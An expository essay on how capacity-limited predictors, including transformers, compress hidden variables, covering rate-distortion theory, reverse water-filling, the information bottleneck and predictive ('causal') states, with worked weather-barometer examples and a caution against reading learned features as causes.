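# How limited predictors compress the hidden variables of their environment, and what this means for reading their features as causes

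## What does it mean to say that a predictor compresses the causes of what it sees?

A predictor is any system that forecasts its observations or acts on forecasts of them. People, animals and trained neural networks are all predictors. A predictor's observations depend on quantities it does not observe, such as the infection that causes a fever, the air mass that brings a change of wind, or a writer's purpose in writing a sentence. Statisticians call these quantities latent variables, or latents. The world usually contains far more latents, with far finer differences among their values, than a limited system has room or time to track, so its internal state holds at best a compressed version of them. Researchers often want to interpret parts of that state as representing particular things in the world, perhaps even the causes of what happens there, but whether they can depends on what information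 the compression keeps.

### From the weather to the forecast

A forecaster who works in a windowless room with only a barometer can still make some short-term forecasts. National Geographic's *barometer* entry explains that meteorologists use barometers this way because a rapid drop in pressure means that a low-pressure system is arriving. In this example, the latent is the air pressure over the region. It moves the barometer's needle, which is the observation. The needle changes what the forecaster believes or writes in a logbook, which is the internal state. The forecaster then uses that state to make a forecast or choose an action, such as keeping the boats in harbour.

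A barometer helps predict a storm only because the two share a cause. Air pressure moves the needle and, by a separate route, brings the storm, so the storm is not on the causal chain that leads to the needle.

Information can go missing in two places. The forecaster may not keep everything the needle shows, or the needle may stick or show too little. Information theorists study the second problem as "indirect" rate-distortion, which *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (2026) describes as the case where the source is observable only through a noisy or incomplete measurement. So when a predictor's internal state lacks some distinction, the cause may be limited memory, or the distinction may never have reached the predictor.

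### Counting what is kept

The standard unit for such losses goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. Entropy, written H(X), is the average uncertainty about a quantity X before anyone looks at it: the sum, over the possible values, of p × log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each value. Suppose the pressure has four equally likely levels, very low, low, high and very high. Then

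H = 4 × ¼ × log₂ 4 = 2 bits,

which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the level. A quantity that never varies has an entropy of zero.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from learning another: I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), where the last term is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. Say the forecaster's logbook has room for a single word, "low" or "high". Whoever reads "low" still cannot tell low from very low, and one bit of uncertainty remains:

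I = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Such a map, which sends several distinct states to one, is a coarse-graining. It is also a simple form of lossy compression, since nobody can reconstruct the original level from the logbook. Lossless compression removes only redundancy, so the original can be recovered exactly. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) give two examples of lossy compression, MP3 files, which leave out frequencies that people mostly cannot hear, and JPEG images, which leave out colour variations that people can hardly see. They argue that training a large language model is also lossy compression, with the training objective determining what is left out, as human hearing does for MP3s.

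Which distinctions a predictor should drop depends on how harmful the resulting mistakes are. *The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2015) gives the example of an animal that uses one internal symbol for both tigers and lions, which does it little harm. Mistaking a tiger for a bush is far more harmful, and also worse than mistaking a bush for a tiger. Engineers express such harm as a distortion, a number for how bad it is to use a given compressed version in place of the true value. The rate is the mutual information, in bits, between the source and its compressed version, and the rate-distortion function gives the smallest rate that keeps the average distortion below a chosen level.

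A good compression in this sense can be very crude. When slime mould cells gather into a fruiting body, each cell tracks only the concentration gradient of one chemical. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2014) uses this example to show that a rough representation of the environment can be enough for making a decision. The cell's state favours information relevant to its task, so it holds little general information about the surroundings, but this doesn't mean the cell is badly designed.

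The limit on what a predictor can hold or process is its capacity, and researchers count it in at least three ways.

- **Bits.** Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, survey models that treat a decision-maker as a channel from situations to actions and put a ceiling on the mutual information between the two.
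- **Dimensions.** These are the numbers that can vary independently within the internal state. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on a synthetic world made of five hidden parts, each with a three-dimensional latent space. Tracking every combination of the parts takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Tracking each part separately takes 5 × 2 = 10, and loses nothing as long as the parts are independent of each other once the observations are given.
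- **Computation.** A forecaster with readings from every weather station and the full equations of the atmosphere may still be unable to finish the sums before tomorrow.

Limits on bits, dimensions and speed can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A single dimension could in principle hold any number of bits, if the predictor could store one number to enough decimal places, and a predictor with ample memory may be too slow to use it. A claim that a system has "limited capacity" is therefore incomplete without a unit.

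### Beliefs and the features that carry them

For the rest of the example, suppose the pressure is either low or high, with equal probability, and the needle shows the right level nine times in ten. A reading of "low" moves the odds in favour of low pressure from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.469, so the reading carries about 0.53 bits about the pressure, and no later step in the forecaster's reasoning can increase that amount. If a second barometer with independent errors also reads "low", the odds become 81:1, or nearly 99%. If it reads "high", they return to 1:1.

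These probabilities, which an ideal observer assigns to the latent states after seeing the past, are the forecaster's belief state. When the latents change over time, the observer has to keep updating the probabilities, even if it knows the rules perfectly. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts listening at an unknown point and hears 0, 1 can be certain that the random digit comes next. Someone who hears 1, 0 could be at either of two equally likely positions in the cycle. Different belief states can give the same forecast for the next digit, and here both listeners should give even odds. For the digit after that, the first should be certain of a 0, while the second should give it a probability of only ¼.

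A predictor can merge, without losing any accuracy, all pasts that lead to the same forecast of the entire future. Physicists call such a class of pasts a "causal state". The name can mislead, because defining the class doesn't involve setting or changing anything, so "predictive state" is safer.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses "belief state" more loosely, for any function of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does. That definition does not refer to the environment's hidden states, and the complete, uncompressed history satisfies it. Here "belief state" always means probabilities over hidden states.

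A feature is a direction, a subspace or some other readable quantity in a predictor's internal state. In one experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states. They recorded the 64 numbers the network computes at one stage and used linear regression to look for the ideal observer's beliefs among them. They found the beliefs in a two-dimensional subspace, which is large enough because the beliefs are three probabilities that sum to one. That subspace is a feature, and it closely matches a belief state. The experiment doesn't show whether anything in the subspace corresponds to a cause.

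### Observing a value and setting it

To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving the other causal relations unchanged. This is usually written do(X = x). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The knob and the gas connection fix the gas level, the gas level and the igniter fix the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. If the knob is on high and someone forces the flame to low by other means, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because the intervention changes the flame's effects and not its causes. A cook who only *observed* a low flame, with the igniter pressed, would rightly infer that the gas level was low.

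The same contrast shows up in the barometer example as a difference between two probabilities. Let storms follow low pressure on 80% of days and high pressure on 10%. When the forecaster sees the needle at "low", the chance of a storm is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%.

Now let someone set the needle to "low" by hand, on days picked by a coin toss. The needle no longer carries any news about the air, and the chance of a storm is what it is on an average day:

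0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%.

The chance of a storm would also be 45% with the needle forced to "high". The coin toss is essential because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* entry points out, an experimenter who checks the real pressure first and sets the dial to match will still find that the needle's position goes with the storm, even though the needle has no effect on it.

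A causal variable is one that changes other variables when something sets it from outside. It is causal only with respect to the variables it changes. The needle's position, for example, affects what the forecaster believes but not the storm. People don't have to be able to set the variable themselves, so air pressure is a causal variable for storms even though no forecaster can control it.

### Three things a feature could match

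Suppose an investigator finds a feature inside a predictor that rises and falls with the weather. It could match the latent variable that generated the data, here the air pressure. It could match the summary that best predicts the data, here the odds the forecaster has reached from the readings so far. Or it could match a variable that someone could act on to change the outcome. These three tend to vary together in well-behaved examples, so they are easy to confuse, but each can vary without the others.

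The latent and the summary differ whenever the evidence misleads. On one high-pressure day in a hundred, both barometers wrongly read "low". A feature that matches the summary will then give odds of 81:1 for low pressure, which is correct given the readings, while a feature that matched the latent would indicate high pressure. An investigator who called the 81:1 odds an error would be mistaken about what the feature tracks.

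Latents also differ from causes of the outcome. A worn spring in the barometer is a latent because it affects every reading and nobody observes it. A careful forecaster would estimate its effect and correct for it, but replacing the spring would not prevent a storm. A cause can also be missing from the summary. The flame in the grill depends on oxygen, which the encyclopedia's model leaves out because it assumes a sufficient supply. If oxygen never varies in a predictor's experience, its entropy there is zero, and the predictor can ignore it without losing accuracy. Cutting off the oxygen would still put out the flame, so low prediction error on past data does not rule out a missing cause.

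*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) describes an experiment on very small transformers that shows several of these gaps at once. The data came from a hidden two-valued "parent" and two "children", each of which copies the parent's value with a fixed probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The three appear as symbols in random order, so the network must often guess the parent from one or both children, like the forecaster with two barometers. Before the parent appears, the ideal belief takes one of five values, which are strongly or weakly positive, strongly or weakly negative, and neutral. Mohammadpour and Franke looked for this belief in all 45 trained networks, just after the step that combines the symbols. The coordinate they found there takes only three values, which give the direction of the evidence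 but not its strength. A later normalisation step largely restores the strength according to how many children have appeared. Someone who read only that coordinate would have found a coarser version of the belief, which is itself a summary of evidence about the parent.

Mohammadpour and Franke then pushed the networks' internal state along this coordinate. The predictions for the parent and for the unseen child shifted together, as Bayes's rule requires, so the feature has a causal effect inside the network. Mohammadpour and Franke distinguish this "within-model" causality from the "behind-data" causality of the process that produced the symbols, and add that the parent's exact causal role cannot be recovered in their set-up. This is a general problem, because a parent that drives both children produces the same statistical patterns as a chain that runs from one child, through the parent,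 to the other. Setting the first child would change the second in a chain, but not in the process that generated the data. Training a network only to predict the symbols therefore does not favor different features in the two cases.

If a predictor keeps only a coarse version of the latents, weighted by its task, do its features match the latents that generated the data, the summary that best predicts the data, or the variables that someone could set to change what happens? Training for prediction directly rewards matching the summary. It rewards matching the latents, or the variables one could act on, only as far as this improves the forecasts, and a limited predictor has to simplify all three.

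## Which details does the best lossy code drop first?

A limited predictor has to leave something out. For simple sources, rate-distortion theory lets us calculate exactly which omissions do the least harm, if we specify the probability of each source value and a distortion for every possible substitution.

### The floor under every code

Write X for the source, Z for its compressed version and d(x,z) for the distortion when z stands in for x. The rate-distortion function is

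R(D) = min I(X;Z), over all rules p(z|x) whose average distortion is at most D.

A rule p(z|x) gives the probability of each version z for each value x, so the minimum includes rules that involve chance. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, explains that any information Z contains about X must have come through the encoder, so mutual information measures the bits the code must carry. Without the limit on distortion, the minimum would be a code that records nothing. One can also fix the number of bits and minimise distortion, which Arumugam and colleagues describe as more suitable in some settings.

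Take air pressure that is low or high with equal probability, and count each wrong record as 1 and each right one as 0. Then R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability D. A record that may be wrong one time in ten needs

R(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The barometer with the 90% reliable needle supplied exactly that much information about the air, so no instrument of the same accuracy could carry less. If a quarter of the records may be wrong, 0.189 bits are enough.

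To see why no code can beat R(D), suppose someone stores each block of n independent days as one of M possible entries. An entry carries at most log₂ M bits. The reconstruction depends on the weather only through the entry, so it can't carry more than that. Because the days are independent, the information about the whole block is at least the sum of the information about the single days. For day i, with average distortion Dᵢ, that is at least R(Dᵢ), since R is by definition a minimum. The last step uses the shape of the curve. R(D) is convex, meaning that each further unit of tolerated error saves fewer bits, so a code gains nothing by being careful on some days and careless on others. Altogether,

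log₂ M ≥ I(block; reconstruction) ≥ Σ I(Xᵢ;Zᵢ) ≥ Σ R(Dᵢ) ≥ n R(D).

The argument never mentions how the code works, so it applies equally to a logbook, a nerve and a trained network.

### Finding the best code in two alternating steps

Most sources have no simple formula for R(D). In 1972, Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published a method for computing it. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm weights distortion by β, in bits per unit of distortion, and searches for the rule that minimises I(X;Z) + β × (average distortion).

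Suppose it rains on three days in ten, each day is logged as "wet" or "dry", a wrong entry counts as an error of 1, and β is 2. The algorithm starts from a guess about how often each entry will appear, say half the time each.

1. For each kind of day, multiply the frequency of each entry by 2^(−β × distortion), which is 1 for the right entry and ¼ for the wrong one, and rescale so that the results add up to 1. On a wet day "wet" gets 0.5 and "dry" gets 0.125, or 80% and 20%. On a dry day the figures are reversed.
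2. Work out how often each entry would now appear. "Wet" has a frequency of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%.

We then repeat both steps with the new frequencies. The share of days logged as "wet" falls to 31% in the second round and 26% in the third, and settles at one in six. By then the log has "wet" for only four in nine wet days and one in 21 dry days. It is wrong on 20% of days and carries 0.16 bits of information about the weather per day.

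So the best lossy log records the rarer weather less often than it occurs. If β falls below log₂(0.7/0.3), about 1.22 bits per error, every entry is "dry", so the log is wrong on 30% of days and carries no information about the weather.

Neither step can raise the total being minimised, and *The information bottleneck method* cites a lemma that guarantees convergence to the overall minimum. It also notes that the algorithm takes the set of possible entries as given and only decides how to use them. The algorithm can stop using "wet", for example, but it cannot add "drizzle". Drawing the whole curve requires running it at many values of β. In *A Constrained BA Algorithm for Rate-Distortion and Distortion-Rate Functions*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead adjust β during the run to reach a chosen distortion directly.

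### Three latents and a few bits

The rule for what to drop is easiest to see with latents that vary continuously. Suppose a latent has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with variance σ², and the distortion is the squared error. Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith (2018), in *Analog-to-Digital Compression*, give the smallest possible error at rate R as

D = σ² × 2^(−2R).

Each bit therefore cuts the error to a quarter. With several independent latents and one budget, the quantity to minimise is the sum of σᵢ² × 2^(−2Rᵢ). Differentiating with respect to Rᵢ gives −2 ln 2 × Dᵢ, so a small extra amount of rate reduces the total in proportion to the error that latent i still has. The next fraction of a bit should go to whichever latent has the most error left, and latents that tie should share it equally. When the budget runs out, every latent that has received any bits has the same remaining error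 θ, and the others have their full variance:

Dᵢ = min(σᵢ², θ), Rᵢ = max(0, ½ log₂(σᵢ²/θ)).

Engineers call this reverse water-filling. They picture θ as a water level, and latents whose variance lies below the surface get no bits.

Let the variances be 16, 4 and 1, with all errors counting equally.

| Budget (bits) | First latent (variance 16) | Second latent (variance 4) | Third latent (variance 1) | Total squared error |
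|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.89 |

The first bit reduces the first latent's error from 16 to 4, which equals the second's. The two then share further bits equally, so each has an error of 2 at a budget of 2 bits and an error of 1 at 3 bits. The third latent has an error of 1 without any bits, so it gets a share only when the budget exceeds 3 bits. Giving each latent one bit instead would raise the total error at 3 bits from 3 to 5.25.

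Seen from the other direction, as the budget shrinks from 4 bits, the third latent's share shrinks smoothly until it reaches zero at 3 bits, and then it stays at zero. A predictor with 2.9 bits that follows the optimal rule doesn't have a faint or blurry version of the third latent. It has none. At very small budgets only the component with the largest variance gets any rate, as *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) shows. (If the latents are correlated, one first has to convert them into independent components, a step that *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) sets out.)

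Sources with discrete values also have thresholds, as the vanishing entry "wet" suggests. In *Critical Slowing Down Near Topological Transitions in Rate-Distortion Problems*, Agmon, Benger and colleagues (2021) computed the best codes for four points in a plane with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. When the penalty on distortion is small, one representative stands for all four points. As the penalty grows, a second, a third and a fourth representative come into use at three critical values. Just above each critical value, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs about ten times as many iterations to converge. A lower rate usually means fewer representatives, though Agmon and colleagues mention known exceptions.

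*SPECTRA* (2026) describes a method that uses the same rule to compress a language model's key-value cache, the intermediate results the model stores about text it has already read. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with an average budget of 1 bit per coordinate, only about 768 of the 1,024 coordinates receive any bits. Engineers imposed this allocation on the model, so it is not evidence that a network learns to allocate its own capacity this way.

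### Where the task comes in

So far an error in one latent has counted as much as the same error in any other. Suppose we instead multiply the third latent's squared error by 64, perhaps because a small mistake about it can sink a boat. The algebra stays the same, with weight times variance in place of variance, so the three latents have weighted variances of 16, 4 and 64. A 1-bit budget now goes wholly to the third latent and cuts its weighted error from 64 to 16, for a total of 36. Giving that bit to the first latent would leave a total of 72. Beyond 1 bit, the third and first latents share the additional bits, and the second gets nothing until the budget passes 3 bits.

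The latents vary and affect one another as before, but the best code now keeps longest the latent it previously dropped first. In rate-distortion theory, the task affects the best code only through the distortion measure, which is also how MP3 compression takes human hearing into account. For a predictor that acts on its forecasts, the distortion could be regret, meaning the reward it loses by relying on the compressed version.

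The formula doesn't include causal importance. Suppose that in the equal-weights case only the third latent would change the outcome if someone set it, while the first is a large but harmless fluctuation. At 3 bits or less, the best code still ignores the third latent. Its causal role would affect the result only if whoever chose the distortion had weighted errors about it heavily. Even a heavily weighted latent gets no bits if its variance is zero, as with the oxygen around the gas grill.

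The order also depends on how much of each latent's variation reaches the predictor. Suppose the first latent, with variance 16, is visible only through noise of variance 240. The best estimate from one observation has a variance of only 16²/(16 + 240) = 1, so the best code allocates bits to this latent as if its variance were 1. The other 15 units of error remain however many bits are available. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) covers a more general case, in which the code has to preserve both a hidden state and the observation. For Gaussian observations that depend linearly on the state, and under a further condition on the matrices involved, the solution is again reverse water-filling, but with weighted water levels.

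### How many bits does a richer world need?

Marzen and DeDeo ask how an organism's perceptual code should grow as its environment becomes more complex. Their model environment has N equally likely states, so its entropy is log₂ N. Distortion, the harm done by misperceiving a state, is zero for correct recognition and is drawn independently at random for each of the N² − N possible confusions. The organism's fitness falls as D + r/β rises, where D is its average distortion and r is the rate of its code. The model assumes that the organism's code achieves the lowest average distortion possible at its rate. The rate term is meant to reflect a physical burden, since the rate sets a lower limit on the number of neurons needed to relay the signal.

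Which details the best code drops first depends on the least harmful mistake the environment allows, which Marzen and DeDeo call the minimal confound. In one set of their simulations, every confusion produced a distortion of at least 1, and the environment's size, N, ranged from 20 to 200. As N increased, the rate-distortion curves converged where the tolerated distortion was above 1, but the required rate kept growing where it was below 1.

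An organism that tolerates more than the minimal confound can treat some states as synonyms. If P is the probability that a randomly drawn confusion costs less than D, each state has about N × P harmless stand-ins. An organism that records only "one of these" reduces its uncertainty from log₂ N to log₂(N × P), and the N cancels:

R(D) ≤ log₂(1/P).

Suppose the losses from confusing states follow an exponential distribution that starts at zero, and the organism accepts 1% of the average loss from guessing at random. Then about one state in a hundred is a synonym, and 6.6 bits are enough for any number of states. Accepting only 0.1% raises this upper bound to 10 bits, though better codes need fewer. The severity of the worst confusions doesn't affect the bound, which depends only on how common the harmless ones are.

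When an organism tolerates less error than the minimal confound, every synonym causes too much error, so the organism has to identify the exact state much of the time. The required rate therefore grows linearly with log₂ N, where N is the number of states. For example, an organism that tolerates half the minimal confound needs at least 4 bits for a thousand states and 9 for a million.

Marzen and DeDeo draw an evolutionary prediction from this. An organism stays below the threshold only if its metabolic efficiency keeps pace with log N. If the environment grows richer too fast for its efficiency to keep up, the organism moves back towards the threshold, where it can barely make the least important distinctions. They call this "poised perception". For instance, a predator that can barely tell two toxic species apart would also be fooled by a harmless mimic that resembles one of them about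 as closely as the other does.

This prediction is still untested, but Marzen and DeDeo suggest experiments, such as training people on increasingly hard discrimination tasks. How well it applies to real environments depends mostly on the assumption that costs are drawn at random. The ceiling still holds if the costs are somewhat correlated, as long as the number of harmless synonyms grows in proportion to N. It fails for a single Gaussian latent with squared error, where raising the variance from 16 to 64 always requires one more bit for the same accuracy. Adding more kinds of things to an environment may therefore not make it harder to represent, but widening the range of its quantities does. The model also treats the code as a look-up table and leaves out the resources needed to use it.

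Their companion paper, *Weak universality in sensory tradeoffs* (2016), finds that in large environments the rate-distortion curve is almost the same for every random draw of the costs. The best codes, however, differ greatly from one draw to the next. Measuring how many bits an organism devotes to perception would therefore tell us very little about which distinctions it makes.

### From the bound to an actual predictor

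R(D) describes the best code for a source whose probabilities and distortions are already known. A learner has to pick these up from experience, and nothing in the theorem guarantees that it will end up near the curve. In the look-up-table model the problem is convex, so a process of small improvements can't get stuck at an inferior local optimum. But *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (2025) proves that no universal algorithm can compute the optimal rule p(z|x), even with full knowledge of the source. This is compatible with the convergence of Blahut-Arimoto, because a procedure can converge even if we can't always tell how close it has come.

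R(D) is the rate that codes can approach when they encode very many items together, and short codes do worse. Krishnamachari works out the best code for three days at a time from a source like the rain log, wet three days in ten. The code has four possible entries (no wet day, or one wet day in any of the three positions). It uses 0.667 bits a day and is wrong on 8.1% of days, while the limit for that accuracy is 0.475 bits. The excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the block length. To keep errors within 10% in nine blocks out of ten, the rain log needs roughly 0.48 bits a day with blocks of 100 days and 0.42 with blocks of 10,000, against a limit of 0.412.

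Few predictors can wait 10,000 days before recording anything. Lloyd (1977), in *Rate vs. Fidelity for the Binary Source*, studied fixed rules that introduce errors into a stream of binary symbols so that it can be sent in fewer bits, and found that a stricter bound applies when the rule cannot look ahead.

How much this matters depends on what the budget limits. If it limits mutual information, a noisy response can reach the curve on single items, as the barometer does because its noise has the ideal form. If it limits the number of distinct states the predictor can be in, coding one item at a time increases the error. For Gaussian latents at high rates, Kipnis and colleagues put the squared error at 1.42 times the ideal when the code can use shorter labels for more common values, and 2.72 times when all labels have the same length. Removing the excess error would take about 0.25 more bits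 per latent in the first case and 0.72 in the second.

The handicap can also change which latents are kept. In the earlier example, the latents have variances 16, 4 and 1 and equal weights. Suppose the predictor codes each latent separately, one moment at a time and in whole bits. The best two-level (1-bit) code for a Gaussian leaves 36% of the variance, where the ideal is 25%, and the best four-level (2-bit) code leaves 12%, where the ideal is 6%. With a budget of 2 bits, this predictor minimizes total error by using both on the first latent, which leaves an error of 6.9. Assigning one bit each to the first and second would leave 8.3. The latents still drop out in the same order, but the second gets no bits until the budget reaches 3, whereas the ideal code tracks it as soon as the budget passes 1 bit.

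## What does a predictor with limited memory keep of the past?

Rate-distortion theory can rank details only after someone has specified how bad each mistake is. For a predictor, the obvious measure of a past detail's importance is how much it helps forecast the future. The information bottleneck turns this idea into a formula.

### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the method in 1999, in *The information bottleneck method*, because the right distortion measure is rarely available. Speech is one of their examples. Nobody has a full list of the acoustic details that matter to a listener, but anyone with recordings and transcripts can measure how much information a compressed recording still carries about the words. Identifying the speaker would require a different compression of the same recordings. The method therefore starts from the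 joint statistics of a signal X and a relevant variable Y, and looks for the rule p(z|x) that minimises

I(X;Z) − β × I(Z;Y).

The first term is the rate, and the second is the information that the compressed version Z gives about Y. The trade-off parameter β sets how many bits of memory are worth using for one bit of relevant information. At β = 0 the best code stores nothing, and as β grows, saving memory matters less.

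In the barometer example, the four pressure levels are equally likely, and storms follow on 80% of days when the pressure is low or very low and on 10% of other days. Recording the exact level takes 2 bits, of which only 0.397 are about the storm. A logbook that records only "low" or "high" takes 1 bit and still keeps all 0.397, because the levels it merges lead to the same forecast. Any logbook that stores less than 1 bit must lose some of the distinction between "low" and "high". Such a logbook keeps at most about half a bit of storm information per bit stored, so if β is below about 2, the best logbook is blank.

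The best rule always has the form

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) × 2^(−β × D(x,z)), with D(x,z) = Σ p(y|x) × log₂[p(y|x)/p(y|z)], summed over y.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures, in bits, how much worse a forecast of Y is on average when based on the entry z instead of the true signal x. D is 1.97 bits when a low-pressure day is stored under an entry that forecasts a 10% chance of storms, and zero when "low" and "very low" share an entry. The formula matches the first step of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, except that D replaces a distortion measure that someone had to choose. Averaged over all signals and entries, D equals I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), the relevant information that the code loses.

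The equations are "self-consistent" because they run in a circle. D depends on what each entry forecasts, which depends on the signals that share the entry, which in turn depends on D. The algorithm goes round this circle by repeating the two Blahut-Arimoto steps and adding a third, which recalculates what each entry forecasts:

p(y|z) = Σ p(y|x) × p(x|z), summed over x.

In Blahut-Arimoto, the meaning of each entry stays fixed. When the meanings can change too, the iterations still converge, but the problem is no longer convex in all its variables together, and *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) points out that the equations also have solutions that fall short of the best trade-off. A learner that improves its code in small steps can therefore get stuck with inferior features, which couldn't happen in the look-up-table model with fixed penalties.

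### From pasts to predictive states

For prediction, X is the past and Y is the future. Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, reach the same problem from rate-distortion theory. They want memory states R that shield the future from the past, so that someone who knows the current state gains nothing by also looking up the history. The shortfall is I(past; future | R), the information that the history still adds. They use it as the distortion and minimise

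I(past; R) + β × I(past; future | R).

The shortfall is the total predictable information minus the part that R captures, so this is the bottleneck again. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (Huang, 2026) applies the idea to neural networks that forecast a representation of future observations. If adding older observations to the network's state improves the forecast, the state is missing useful information.

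When β is very large, each past goes to the entry whose forecast is closest to its own. With enough entries the divergence falls to zero, and two pasts then share an entry exactly when

P(future | first past) = P(future | second past).

These classes are the predictive states. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) connected them to the bottleneck soon after it appeared, and *Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) proves that the bottleneck recovers them in this limit. The proof requires that memory be penalized, however slightly. Without a penalty, a predictor that keeps its entire history scores exactly as well as one that merges every pair of pasts it can without losing accuracy, so rewarding accuracy alone doesn't favour merging.

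The excess entropy, E = I(past; future), is the most information about the future that any predictor could extract from the past. The statistical complexity, C_μ, is the entropy of the predictive states, or the average number of bits a lossless predictor has to store. *Computational Mechanics* proves that no other lossless set of states has lower entropy. A lossless predictor can't put pasts that lead to different forecasts in the same state, so its states are either the predictive states or finer subdivisions of them, and subdividing never lowers entropy.

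C_μ is never smaller than E. The predictive state S captures everything predictable, so

E = I(S; future) = H(S) − H(S | future) = C_μ − H(S | future),

and the last term can't be negative. It is the doubt that remains, even for someone who has seen the whole future, about which state the process was in. For the repeating sequence 0011 there is no such doubt, and both numbers are 2 bits. Now take a random sequence in which a 1 always follows a 0 and a fair coin decides every other symbol, which physicists call the Golden Mean Process. Its two predictive states are "the last symbol was 0" and "the last symbol was 1", with probabilities ⅓ and ⅔, so C_μ is 0.92 bits. But E is only 0.25 bits, because a 1 can come next in either state and so doesn't settle which one it was.

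### Why "causal state" is a misleading name

Almost all of this literature calls predictive states "causal states", although their definition involves no intervention. *Computational Mechanics* says that causality enters "only in an extremely weak sense", namely Hume's, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. *Causal blankets* (2020) adds that such states are guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened otherwise only if the system is fully observed. If some variables are hidden, one should read them as states with the greatest predictive power.

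A forecaster who sees only a barometer needle has to treat the states they remember as useful for predicting the weather, without assuming that those states cause it. The same caution applies to Marzen and Crutchfield's "causal information bottleneck", which involves no interventions. A later method of the same name does involve them.

Crutchfield, James and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems*, make a better comparison, likening predictive states to the temperature and pressure of a gas. The same temperature and pressure can describe an enormous number of molecular arrangements. The comparison illustrates coarse-graining but leaves open whether anyone could act on the result.

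### Lossy predictive states

At finite β, the solutions are lossy predictive states. These are groups of pasts, often with probabilistic membership, that give up some accuracy for a smaller memory. This loss can make a deterministic environment look random. Still and colleagues compressed the repeating sequence 0011, which is fully deterministic, from four states to two. In one state, the best one-bit model predicts 00 or 11 as the next two symbols with equal probability, and in the other it predicts 01 or 10 with equal probability.

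In that case, each bit of memory saved loses one bit of prediction. Other processes lose less. One example repeats two coin tosses followed by a third symbol, which is 0 if the tosses agree and 1 if they differ. Looking at three past symbols and two future ones, Still and colleagues found eight predictive states, none of which could be merged without losing predictive information. Their best four-state model was a third of the full size and kept half of the predictable information. Keeping 90% took about 70% of the full size.

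Such calculations soon become too large for any computer, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Limiting them to short windows can miss most of what is predictable. In the Even Process, for example, 1s come only in blocks of even length, so a predictor must know whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. Marzen and Crutchfield, in the paper with the slime mould example, calculate that windows of three past and two future symbols capture only 27% of what is predictable in this process. Windows of eight past and eight future symbols are enough to capture 90%, but they require good estimates of the probabilities of about 10,000 different sequences.

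They remedy this by proving that compressing the past to keep information about the future gives the same answer as compressing the *predictive states* for that purpose. The future can likewise be reduced to classes of futures that imply the same odds about the past. Two pasts in one predictive state have identical forecasts, so they incur the same loss whichever code entry represents them, and a code gains nothing by treating them differently. The theorem requires that the loss depend on a past only through its forecast. It can fail if the loss depends on the output of a particular flawed forecasting program that uses irrelevant parts of the history.

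For the Even Process, an unmanageable table of sequences becomes a two-by-two table. Each bit of memory then yields exactly one bit of prediction, and the best code jumps from storing nothing to distinguishing both states at β = 1. Codes computed from short windows had suggested several thresholds at higher values of β, and so intermediate levels of detail that the process does not have. The shortcut requires finding the predictive states first, which Marzen and Crutchfield expect to be computationally intractable in general when only samples are available.

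They also computed the order in which features appear in a chaotic system. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply its distance from the nearer end by about 1.77, and repeat with the result. The observer doesn't see the number, only a 0 when it is below one half and a 1 otherwise. This hidden quantity has infinitely many possible values, but at this setting the symbols have just four predictive states, which Marzen and Crutchfield label A to D. As β rises and the allowed error falls, the code distinguishes more of them:

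| β | What the code represents |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | One state, with no useful distinctions |
| 1.9 | A, and a blend of C and D |
| 3.1 | A, B, and a blend of C and D |
| Unlimited | A, B, C and D separately |

So A is the most valuable distinction for this predictor, followed by B, and telling C from D is the last distinction it adds. Ranking the states by how well they determine the next symbol would put C ahead of B. The rankings differ because the bottleneck counts information about the whole future, so what a limited predictor keeps depends on how far ahead it has to predict.

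### Two hidden states, infinitely many predictive states

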